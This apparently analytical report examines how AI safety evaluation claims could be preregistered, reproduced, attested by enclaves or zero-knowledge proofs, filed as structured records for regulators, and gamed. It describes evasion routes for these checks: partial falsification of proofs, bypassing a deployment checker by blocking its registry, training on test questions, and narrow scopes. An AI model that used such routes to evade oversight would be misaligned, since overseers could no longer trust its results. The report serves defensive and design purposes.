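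*Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. The document's glossary describes preregistration as best practice and sets a high standard for it. Evaluators would write and approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model to be tested.

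The document's main instructions are more modest. Evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring, record every change they make while tuning a test, and use separate questions for tuning and for the final result. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

Separating the questions gives some of the same protection as waiting for a new model, because a prompt tuned on one set may not work on the other. But an evaluator who holds both sets can look at the final questions early, so it would be safer for someone else to keep them. A benchmark with 500 questions would also leave only 100 to 150 for the final result, which is at best barely enough to support a 2% limit on harmful answers, even if none are found. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and safety evaluators will often need a larger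 final set.

A separate project called Evals-consensus is trying to get evaluators to agree on common practices. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes the project as, in effect, a preregistered protocol. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reports that by June the project had published its first guidance and a signed public statement. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, which is a much broader aim than fixing criteria in advance.

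The network's document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of how much a model helps people do harmful things. Many of the tests used in the biggest release decisions fall into these groups, as would Model X's simulated break-in. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has written that the network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

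## Reproducing or attesting the evidence behind a claim

A registered plan shows what an evaluator intended to do, but not whether the published result is correct. The usual way to check is to repeat the work, and researchers in several sciences have built tools that make this easier. AI developers often can't or won't give outsiders what they need to do this, so researchers are also developing ways to prove that a particular model produced a particular result while keeping the model secret.

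### Badges, packages and nanopublications

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges for a paper's artifacts, which are the code, data and other files behind its results. One badge means that the files are in a public archive, and another means that reviewers have examined them. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that authors can show proprietary files to reviewers without publishing them. Other badges mean that another team has obtained the paper's results, with or without the authors' files. Separate badges are useful because a public archive can hold code that doesn't run, and working code can produce a wrong result.

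A research package with recorded provenance contains the files and a machine-readable record of which program produced each file and from which inputs. An auditor with such a package for Model X could trace the figure of 4 successes back to the log, the scorer and the exact version of network B.

A nanopublication stores a single scientific claim as data. It has three parts: the claim (for example, that a gene is linked to a disease), where the claim came from, and who published it and when. The format is probably the closest older one to a claim record, but it doesn't require a threshold, a falsifier or a gate.

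Authors don't always share their files, even when a journal requires it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a 2006 study of the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking*, which had a mandatory data archive. Only 68 of 266 papers had an entry in the archive, and the researchers could reproduce the published results of only 14 of 62 empirical studies. These figures cover one journal and have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the rule helped. But they suggest that a regulator should confirm that files exist and run before accepting a record that cites them.

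Missing materials can make checking impossible. In cancer biology, a project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Only 2% of the studies had open data, and none had a protocol detailed enough to follow. The team repeated 50 of the experiments, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. But good materials don't guarantee that a finding is true. In psychology, another project repeated 100 studies using the original materials, and only 36% gave a significant result in the same direction.

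Machine-learning researchers seem to share more code than they used to. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams counted NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found an increase between 2019 and 2024. They call this an imperfect measure. The count would also rise if the conference accepted more papers, and a link to GitHub doesn't mean anyone has run the code.

### Why AI results are harder to repeat

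An outsider who reruns a test through a company's online service can't be sure of reaching the same model, and the company may have retired it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a provider could make without telling users. It could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, cut off part of a long input, change the hidden instructions or reuse an earlier answer to a similar question. Each change saves money, and users can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone.

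A language model's outputs can vary even if nobody changes anything. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 then rounds to 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the order inside a language model depends on its software and on how many requests it processes together. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

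Chance is probably a bigger problem for claim records. If Model X's true success rate is 0.8%, a second run of 500 attempts would produce exactly 4 successes only about 20% of the time. It would produce 5 or more about 37% of the time, which would leave the claim undecided under the careful rule. An auditor shouldn't treat that result as a failed reproduction. Agreeing beforehand to combine the two runs would be better, and up to 12 successes in 1,000 attempts would then support the claim.

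Some materials are also too dangerous to share. For example, a good set of questions about making biological weapons, with correct answers, would help people who want to make them.

### Three tiers of disclosure

In most of machine learning, researchers are expected to share more when a claim matters more. Vishwarupe and colleagues think AI safety reverses this, because its most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. Their proposal for NeurIPS gives a claim less weight if fewer people can examine its evidence. It has three tiers of disclosure: public, controlled (open only to a confidential panel) and restricted (closed even to the panel). Public disclosure is the default, and authors must justify either of the other tiers in writing.

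The proposal includes an invented paper with one claim in each tier.

| Claim | Tier | What the paper could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| On 2,400 internal prompts, the model stays below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Controlled | A conclusion about the threshold, with the panel's caveats |
| Training changed the refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94% | Public | Ordinary scientific evidence |
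| Ninety days of monitoring suggest no escalation in incidents | Restricted | Background only |

In the example, the panel accepts the first claim within its stated scope but adds three caveats. The evaluators didn't let the model use agent tools and didn't test whether it recognized the evaluation. The AI judge also disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation doesn't include this error. At that rate, the judge would disagree with the human majority on about 190 of the 2,400 scores. This could reverse the conclusion if the model came close enough to the threshold, but the example doesn't specify how close it came. A claim record should include the judge's error in the calculation instead of leaving it as a caveat.

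In the second claim, training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, but that is an increase. A validator would flag this contradiction if the record had separate fields for the two rates and the direction of the change.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the system over three years. In the first year, authors would fill in the inventory as part of the existing checklist. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers, which Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate would take 200 to 300 hours in total. In the third, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier, and authors who claimed the controlled tier in bad faith could have their papers rejected without review.

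They answer five objections. One is that some material is too sensitive to release. They reply that the controlled tier doesn't require release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already work this way. This seems right for material that a few trusted experts can safely see. Another objection is that test conditions differ from real use. They reply that the scope statement makes this difference explicit, which helps readers but doesn't show how large it is.

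Two other objections are that companies may not need NeurIPS's approval and that they might stop submitting papers if the rules were stricter. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit papers because peer review gives them credibility, and that if a company can't meet even the controlled standard, readers learn something about its claim. This reply is the weaker part of their case, because system cards mostly don't go through peer review.

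The last objection is that developers could influence the panel or that its members could leak secrets. The proposed safeguards include three-year terms, access logs and a ban on members reviewing work by anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. These are sensible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few reviewers are qualified and that some have links to the companies. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave some panels without the right expert.

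### Running the test inside protected hardware

A regulator may not want to rely on a panel, and a developer may not want to give a panel its model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave for the audit, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave's hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement that a given process ran on given inputs and produced a given output.

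1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the image and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its files to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
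5. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. Users can also send prompts to a second enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The enclave then signs each answer. This would detect most of the substitutions that Song lists.

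The signed statement links a registered test to its run, which timestamps do not. A developer might still stop a run that was going badly and start again. But the enclave also publishes a signed statement when it starts, so an auditor could look for runs that never produced a result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

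| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and would take about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the expense came from running the model without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

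The accuracy gap matters more for safety. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version, and the compression probably explains part of the lower score. An enclave can prove that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of dangerous abilities, a compressed model might look safer than the model that users get.

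Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found attacks on several enclave designs. A developer could run the audit on hardware from different makers, so that one faulty product couldn't falsify every result. But this would put the model and the test in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak both.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

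A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. For an AI evaluation, the secret is usually the model's weights. The checker doesn't need to trust a hardware company, but the developer has to do much more computing.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why checking can be cheaper than recomputing. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each letter is a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, a checker can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, from a large range and test whether

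A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*.

This check takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the developer didn't know *r* in advance. Proof systems for language models extend this kind of random check to the whole calculation. The checker works from a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmarks. Software converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and creates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the model on the test as usual. For each answer, the software proves that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives that answer to that question. The developer can either publish all the proofs, so that anyone can calculate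 the score, or combine them into a proof of the score alone. A user who later doubts an answer can ask the developer to prove that it came from a model with the same hash.

Proving one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds), and a model runs one step for every token it produces. At that rate, a 500-question test with one-token answers would have taken about 16 days on a single machine.

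Later systems are much faster. According to *DiFR* (2025), one general-purpose compiler needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28,000 times as many parameters as the model in South and colleagues' test. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM, a specialized system, on a similar model. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg had proved a full calculation by a 32-billion-parameter model. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a 4,096-token sequence and cost about 6.4 cents.

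At that price, proofs for 500 short test conversations would cost about $32 and take 13 hours. Break-in attempts are usually much longer, and the longest sequence Solberg tested had 16,384 tokens. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, because Solberg's method is not zero-knowledge. After about 20,000 proofs an observer could work out secret weights, so Solberg recommends the method only for models whose weights are already public.

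Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

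### The model in the proof and the model in use

Both Solberg's system and FlashProve convert the original model to a version that uses only whole numbers, because the usual rounding is hard to prove. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. On general knowledge questions, two of Solberg's converted models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals, which is reassuring but doesn't show that they refuse the same dangerous requests. A regulator could require the developer to offer users the whole-number version. Otherwise, the claim record should list the similarity of the two versions as an assumption.

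Song's design avoids this substitution by checking random samples of the original model's calculation. A provider that falsifies half of the calculation has a 1 in 2^105 chance of passing 105 random checks, so even an enormous number of tries wouldn't help. But the default settings allow a provider to falsify just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the tokens in a reply, without being caught. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model. A developer that wanted a better safety score could change much less, since a few altered words can turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and even that limit might be too high.

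A developer could also train its model on the test questions and then produce a valid proof of its score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor choose the questions only after the developer has committed to the model's weights. The auditor sets the scoring formula and passing range before that commitment, and the developer must then prove whatever score the committed model gets. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for the main parts of the calculation and on text of 512 tokens. The developer eventually sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. An enclave can keep the questions secret so that they can be reused.

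### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another team reruns the shared files | The files produce the reported result, apart from chance | Whether the result holds with other questions or settings |
| A confidential panel approves the claim | Experts who saw the evidence found it adequate | Whether they were right, which readers can't check |
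| An enclave signs the result | A model with this hash got this result on this test, if the hardware is secure | Whether users get the same model, unless it also runs in an enclave |
| A zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed model gets this score on these questions | Whether users get the same model, and how the developer chose the questions |
| A proof of one reply | The committed model can produce this reply to this prompt | How the model responds to anything else |

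Model X's break-in test would be hard to verify with a proof of the model alone, because the proof could show that the model issued each command after receiving certain messages, but not that network B sent them. An enclave could run the model and the simulated network together, if it had enough memory.

None of these methods makes a weak test stronger. South and colleagues write that an attestation of an evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". The hardware in *Attestable Audits* would sign the result of its toxicity test even though only 1.78% of the benchmark's prompts are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in a sample of 500. If the model resisted all nine, the data would still be compatible with a jailbreak success rate of up to 28%, at the same 95% level that Model X's record uses.

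## How regulators and auditors use structured records

A signed and attested result has no effect until a regulator, auditor or buyer reads and acts on it. No regulator appears to read AI safety claims with software yet, so most of the evidence on how structured records get used comes from US agencies that require them for cloud security, drug studies and company accounts. Cloud providers ignored a structured format for years while it was optional. Drug companies often left out required files until the FDA began rejecting their submissions. Rules dating from 2009 require public companies to label the figures in their accounts with machine-readable tags, and some companies still get basic numbers wrong.

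### FedRAMP's optional format

FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for US government use, began developing the OSCAL format with NIST in 2016. In 2025 it handled more than 100 authorizations under its older process, Rev5, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of its newer process, 20x, used OSCAL either, although participants had to submit machine-readable material.

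FedRAMP described a chicken-and-egg problem in which agencies had no structured files to read, and providers had little reason to produce files that no agency was reading. In January 2026 it proposed requiring providers to produce the files first. The proposal would have accepted any public format, not just OSCAL, that at least five certified providers agreed to use and maintain, and would have dropped any format that no provider adopted within a year.

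Most public comments expressed deep concern about the change's complexity, and nearly all commenters asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) narrowed and delayed the proposal. FedRAMP (2026) released the final version in the Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24. The three versions differ enough that anyone relying on an old summary could easily get the dates wrong.

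| Rev5 requirement | January proposal | March notice | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files structured data | All services | Class D (high security) in full; other classes in part | Classes B, C and D file their main security record in JSON, a common data format |
| New applicants | September 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027, or May 1 for Class D | January 1, 2027 |
| Existing services | First annual assessment after September 30, 2026 | First annual assessment after November 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027, with a grace period until the next independent assessment |
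| Loss of certification | After September 30, 2027 | No date given | After February 1, 2028, at the latest |

The September 2026 deadline therefore never took effect, but FedRAMP took back some of its March concessions. Compared with the March notice, more services have to file the JSON record, and existing services have to start three months earlier. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the program will accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, so new applicants will use the Rev5 version of the record for only about five months. The new rules have applied to all new 20x applications since July 4, 2026.

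### A record of security decisions

The main file is the Security Decision Record, which replaces a written security plan. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that agencies assess risk from what a provider has decided and done, so its plans aren't particularly relevant.

FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to explain how it follows each applicable rule, or why it doesn't and what risk this creates for customers. A senior official must accept each exception. The record also includes the provider's own checks, an independent assessor's checks, any replies to the assessor's comments, a version number, and the date and source of the last update.

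The schema that FedRAMP (2026) published is probably the closest thing to a claim record that a US government program now requires. At the top level, it requires only a link to an overview of the package and the list of answers. It has no field for a falsifier, and much of the content is explanation in prose. The numbers are easier for software to check than the prose. Under 20x, Class C services (roughly the old "moderate" level) must include daily measurements for each security indicator, covering up to the past year where available.

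FedRAMP wants more such data because it distrusts written narrative. In its January proposal, it notes that NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans in 1990 and couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". At the start of 2026, providers were still writing a narrative about each security control for people to read, with no direct connection between the text and the system.

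The alternative is what FedRAMP calls deterministic telemetry, facts collected directly from an authoritative source in a way that someone else could reproduce. For example, a provider could export the login settings of its administrator accounts instead of writing that administrators must use two-factor login. This would be better evidence, though the export would still miss any account the provider had forgotten to connect to its login system.

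FedRAMP's definition excludes anything that a generative AI model infers or writes. In an AI safety test, a log of the tested model's answers would probably still qualify, since it is a factual record of what the model produced. But another language model's verdicts on whether those answers were harmful wouldn't qualify. Many safety benchmarks depend on such verdicts, so an AI regulator that adopted the definition unchanged would lose most of those benchmarks' scores. It could instead require claim records to label the raw answers as evidence and the verdicts as opinion.

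### Early results from 20x

FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions in its second 20x pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026. The staff running the program reported that reviews went significantly faster when providers used consistent schema files and clearly defined what would count as a failed check, but they published no review times. The benefit they saw from defining failed checks supports naming pass criteria in advance.

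In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification under the final rules. By then, seven products had the new entry-level certification, and nearly 100 others had started the process, including some from Anthropic. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot. These certifications concern the security of a cloud service, so an agency can't infer from them that the service's model would refuse to help someone attack a network.

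Nobody has yet shown that agencies use the new files. FedRAMP said on its blog that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show it. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May preview of the rules, would have required agencies' compliance software to read and write both OSCAL and JSON. Since November, FedRAMP's public Marketplace has displayed details of individual services from the providers' packages, which is a small sign of progress.

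### Automatic rejection at the FDA

The FDA has measured what happened when its software began rejecting submissions. Drug companies had to follow standard data formats for most studies that started after December 17, 2016. Compliance was poor at first. Of the 3,221 submissions with study data that the FDA checked between that date and March 2018, 1,032 (32%) had critical errors.

In March 2021 the FDA started warning companies about errors that would later lead to rejection. Rejections began on September 15 of that year. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2023) gives the error rate for nonclinical studies, such as toxicology tests in animals, before and after that date.

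| Period | Applications to test drugs in people | New drug applications | Applications for biological products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, range of quarters | 52–61% | 33–47% | 40–85% |
| January–March 2021 | 57% | 32% | 64% |
| April–June 2021 | 51% | 39% | 28% |
| July–September 2021 | 32% | 35% | 20% |
| October–December 2021 | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 2022, range of quarters | 5–8% | 1–8% | 0–9% |

Warnings alone may have helped with some applications, but they made little difference to new drug applications. Their error rate was still 35% in the last quarter before full enforcement, then fell to 1% in the next. There was no comparison group, and there were few biological products. Still, error rates fell sharply in all three groups at about the same time, and enforcement seems to be the best explanation.

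Between September 2021 and February 2023, 453 nonclinical studies failed the most common check, 329 of them (73%) because the company had left out a required file. The FDA uses that file to see when the study began, which determines whether the data standard applies. For a study that began before the standard took effect, a company can pass by submitting a file with a single row.

The software checks that certain files are present and correctly labeled, so the fall in errors isn't evidence of safer drugs or better studies. According to the FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2022), correct labels let reviewers search the files and load the data into analysis programs automatically. That should save time, but the FDA didn't report how much.

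An AI regulator could expect similar gains where developers forget to give the number of attempts or the version of a safeguard. Automatically rejecting incomplete records would probably fix most of these omissions within months.

### Tagged accounts and their readers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the longest experience with structured data that the public also uses. Its 2009 rules require companies to tag the figures in their financial statements in a format called XBRL, so that software can find a figure such as revenue in any company's report. According to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* tag analysis, a company may create its own tag only if the standard list has no suitable one.

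Companies still create many custom tags, which made up 18% of the total in 2023 and 17% in 2024 (XBRL US, 2025). Some are necessary because companies have unusual items to report, but others are not. XBRL International's *SEC reminds filers to avoid custom tags for credit losses* (2024) describes companies that invented tags for credit losses even though standard ones existed, which made their accounts harder to compare.

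AI developers would also be tempted to define custom fields. They would need some to describe new kinds of tests, but if every developer defines its own "attack success rate", a program can't compare the results. The schema's owner would need to review custom fields regularly and add the useful ones to the standard.

Other XBRL mistakes pass a format check. *XBRL Errors* (Morrison, 2025) relays a warning from SEC staff, who in August 2025 were still finding scaling errors in companies' "public float", the market value of shares held by outside investors. If a company with a public float of $75 million enters 75,000,000 in a field that software reads as millions, its float appears to be $75 trillion. The entry is a valid number in the right field, so the software also needs to check that it falls within a plausible range.

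Using the wrong standard tag is harder to catch. The law firm Cooley puts this error first in its list of mistakes in annual reports, *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*. For example, a company might tag share-based pay as a generic expense. Both the tag and the number are valid, so only someone who understands the accounts would notice the mistake.

Research on investors suggests that structured data doesn't help every reader equally. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that trading became more costly around the annual reports of the first companies to use tags. They suggest that smaller investors feared that large ones could process the new data better. Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions*, found that the mandate helped small investment firms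 catch up with large ones. The benefits may have taken time because somebody first had to build affordable tools. Similarly, large companies could be reading claim records well before journalists or small buyers can.

Human review seems to improve the data. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with too many custom tags were more likely to receive letters from the SEC, and that they used fewer custom tags afterward. Reports with custom tags that the SEC had reviewed were also more informative for investors. These are associations, and a company that gets a letter may improve its reporting for other reasons. Software could count the tags, but the SEC still needed staff to write the letters.

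### What AI laws require developers to file

AI laws now require a good deal of disclosure, but almost none of it is in a form that software could check.

| Rule | What companies provide | Form | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act database | A public entry for each high-risk AI system | Machine-readable entries | Originally August 2, 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
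| EU code of practice | A safety report on each of the most capable general-purpose models, sent to the EU's AI Office | Written report | In use since August 2025; EU enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Web pages or documents, including system cards | January 1, 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls still to come | Signed September 29, 2026; auditors due by December 31 |

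The EU database is the only one of these that the law requires to be machine-readable. Its entries cover systems in sensitive areas, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider enters the system's purpose, its inputs and basic logic, whether it is still on the market, and a declaration that it meets the rules. The database has no field for a test result or a pass mark, so software could use it to count hiring systems or find recalled ones, but not to check a safety claim.

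The EU code of practice gets closer to the content of a claim record. Companies that sign it must explain in each report why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. Those conditions could serve as falsifiers. The company must also update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. But the code sets no data format, so a company can describe the conditions in a paragraph that no program could monitor.

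SB 53 has the same limitation, because it lets developers choose how to present their results. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The internal-use summaries cover risks that a rule tied to release would miss. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation.

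The White House Accord is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could include a common format for audit findings. It would be far easier for six companies to agree on a format than for the hundreds of cloud providers in FedRAMP.

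### Audit findings that expire

An auditor's finding can go out of date as quickly as a developer's claim, so Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that findings lapse when a stated condition fails.

Suppose an auditor confirms that Model X's account limit works. The finding might depend on release 3 of the model, version 7 of the misuse filter, and a rule that only two named engineers may change the limit. Software could check every hour whether the deployed model still meets the first two conditions. It could check the third only if the company's access system kept a reliable list of who has permission. If the auditor also relied on something less concrete, such as the security team taking reports seriously, a person would have to recheck it.

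FedRAMP (2026) already uses simpler rules based on dates. A Class C applicant needs an independent assessment from the previous three months and a package that the provider has checked within the previous seven days. If the assessment is older than three months, an assessor need only review the changes since then, but after nine months the applicant needs a new assessment. Dates are easy for software to check but crude, because a model may change the day after an assessment or stay the same for a year. An AI regulator could track reported changes and also set a maximum age for assessments, as a backstop for changes that nobody reported.

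Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still depend on the company for much of their information. Higher levels involve deeper access and more scrutiny of the organization. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They treat the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

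A claim record could include the level as a field, which would let a gate require, for example, at least level 2 for claims about cyberattacks. But the level describes the audit rather than its result, so a program that read only the level would let through a claim that a level 3 audit had found to be false.

Two developers have recently given auditors more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a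 delay.

Embedded auditors with access to a developer's computing logs could look for undisclosed test runs, then sign the record to confirm how many there were. Current agreements may not give auditors access to these logs.

The right to request a delay matters because, if a release gate depends on an auditor's verdict, a finding published a month after the release is too late to block it. Publishing the verdict in the record immediately ("supported", "contradicted" or "not yet reviewed") and leaving the confidential details for later could avoid this. The record should also mark any redacted section as withheld.

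### Buyers, insurers and deployment software

FedRAMP's experience shows that people can misread a simple label. Each federal agency has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using a product, but for years many people inside and outside government thought a "FedRAMP authorization" meant that the whole federal government had accepted it. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification", partly to end the confusion.

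AI buyers could make the same mistake with a record marked "supported". Model X's claim covers general users with five attempts per account and no internet access. A bank that connects the model to its internal systems is outside that scope, even if the claim is true. Purchasing software could catch this by comparing the bank's planned tools and users with the scope fields, instead of relying on the status alone.

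Insurers need to compare many developers, so "attempt" and "success" would have to mean the same thing in each record, and custom fields would be a serious obstacle. Insurers would also need data on losses, because they can't infer from a 0.8% success rate against a simulated network how often real break-ins happen or what they cost. It may take years of insurance claims to work out the relationship. Until then, insurers could use the records for simpler purposes, such as refusing to cover a model whose safety claims have expired.

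Deployment software could also check claim records automatically. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on servers, already lets companies install a checker that blocks programs without a valid signature. A similar checker could look up a model's claims and block the model from starting if one had lapsed. Engineers would have to decide what happens when the registry is offline. If the checker lets the model start anyway, an attacker or a careless employee could bypass the check by blocking its connection to the registry. If it doesn't, a brief network fault could take down a service that thousands of people use. One compromise is to accept a saved copy of the record for a few hours.

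Other people's software must also be able to fetch the records. In October, FedRAMP clarified that providers must publish their public JSON files so that ordinary web applications can read them. Without the right server settings, a browser will block a web application's request for a file that a person can open directly.

### What a regulator would need

A regulator first needs the legal authority to make a record a condition of something developers want. The FDA can refuse a submission, and FedRAMP can revoke a certification with public notice. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer afterward, but it doesn't approve models before release. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, so it could insist on a format more easily than California could. It would probably use these powers only in serious cases.

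Software would reduce the clerical work, but a regulator would still need staff to read justifications and question assumptions. It would also have to decide who builds the tools. FedRAMP estimated that building them itself would take several years and require three to five times its current budget or more, so it has left the job to industry and nonprofit groups, though it does provide a free validator that runs in a web browser. This division of labor seems reasonable for AI too, provided that the regulator keeps control of the schema and the list of required claims.

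Regulators also need a rule for what happens when records are missing. The FDA's is the clearest, because the agency returns any submission that lacks the required file. But it didn't start automatic rejections until almost five years after its first data requirements, and error rates stayed high for most of that time. An AI regulator that waited as long would miss many generations of models. A short warning period, followed by rejections from a fixed date, would give developers time to repair their software without encouraging them to ignore the rule.

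The default should probably differ for models already in use. A provider that misses FedRAMP's final deadline loses its certification even if it is making progress, but it faces no further penalty and can regain certification by meeting the rules. An AI regulator might first restrict new customers or dangerous functions, and withdraw the model only if the record was still missing after a set period.

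Finally, developers need a way to contest the result of an automated check, because its rules can be wrong. FedRAMP had to correct its JSON schemas within three weeks of releasing them. In March 2023 the FDA moved its check for mismatched study numbers from a rejection rule to a separate, medium-severity rule. Those mismatches had caused about 16% of the failures under the old rule. A developer that fails a check should therefore receive the exact rule, the schema version and the value that failed, so it can tell its own mistake from the regulator's.

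Someone with the power to overrule the software should then answer within a fixed time. A new model could wait for that answer, as a drug application does. If the model is already in service, the regulator needs to decide beforehand which functions stay on during the appeal, because a developer has an incentive to prolong an appeal if nothing changes until it ends.

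## How claim records could be gamed

A developer whose release depends on a gate has an incentive to write a claim record that passes it. It can often do so without entering anything false, by choosing a narrow scope, an easy threshold or a lucky run. AI claim records don't exist yet, so the evidence of gaming comes from an AI leaderboard, car testing and company filings.

### Scope and threshold

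Model X's record covers a model with a command line and no internet access. If the developer also sells a version that can browse the web, attackers will probably use that one. The claim would still be true, but it would no longer cover the riskiest use.

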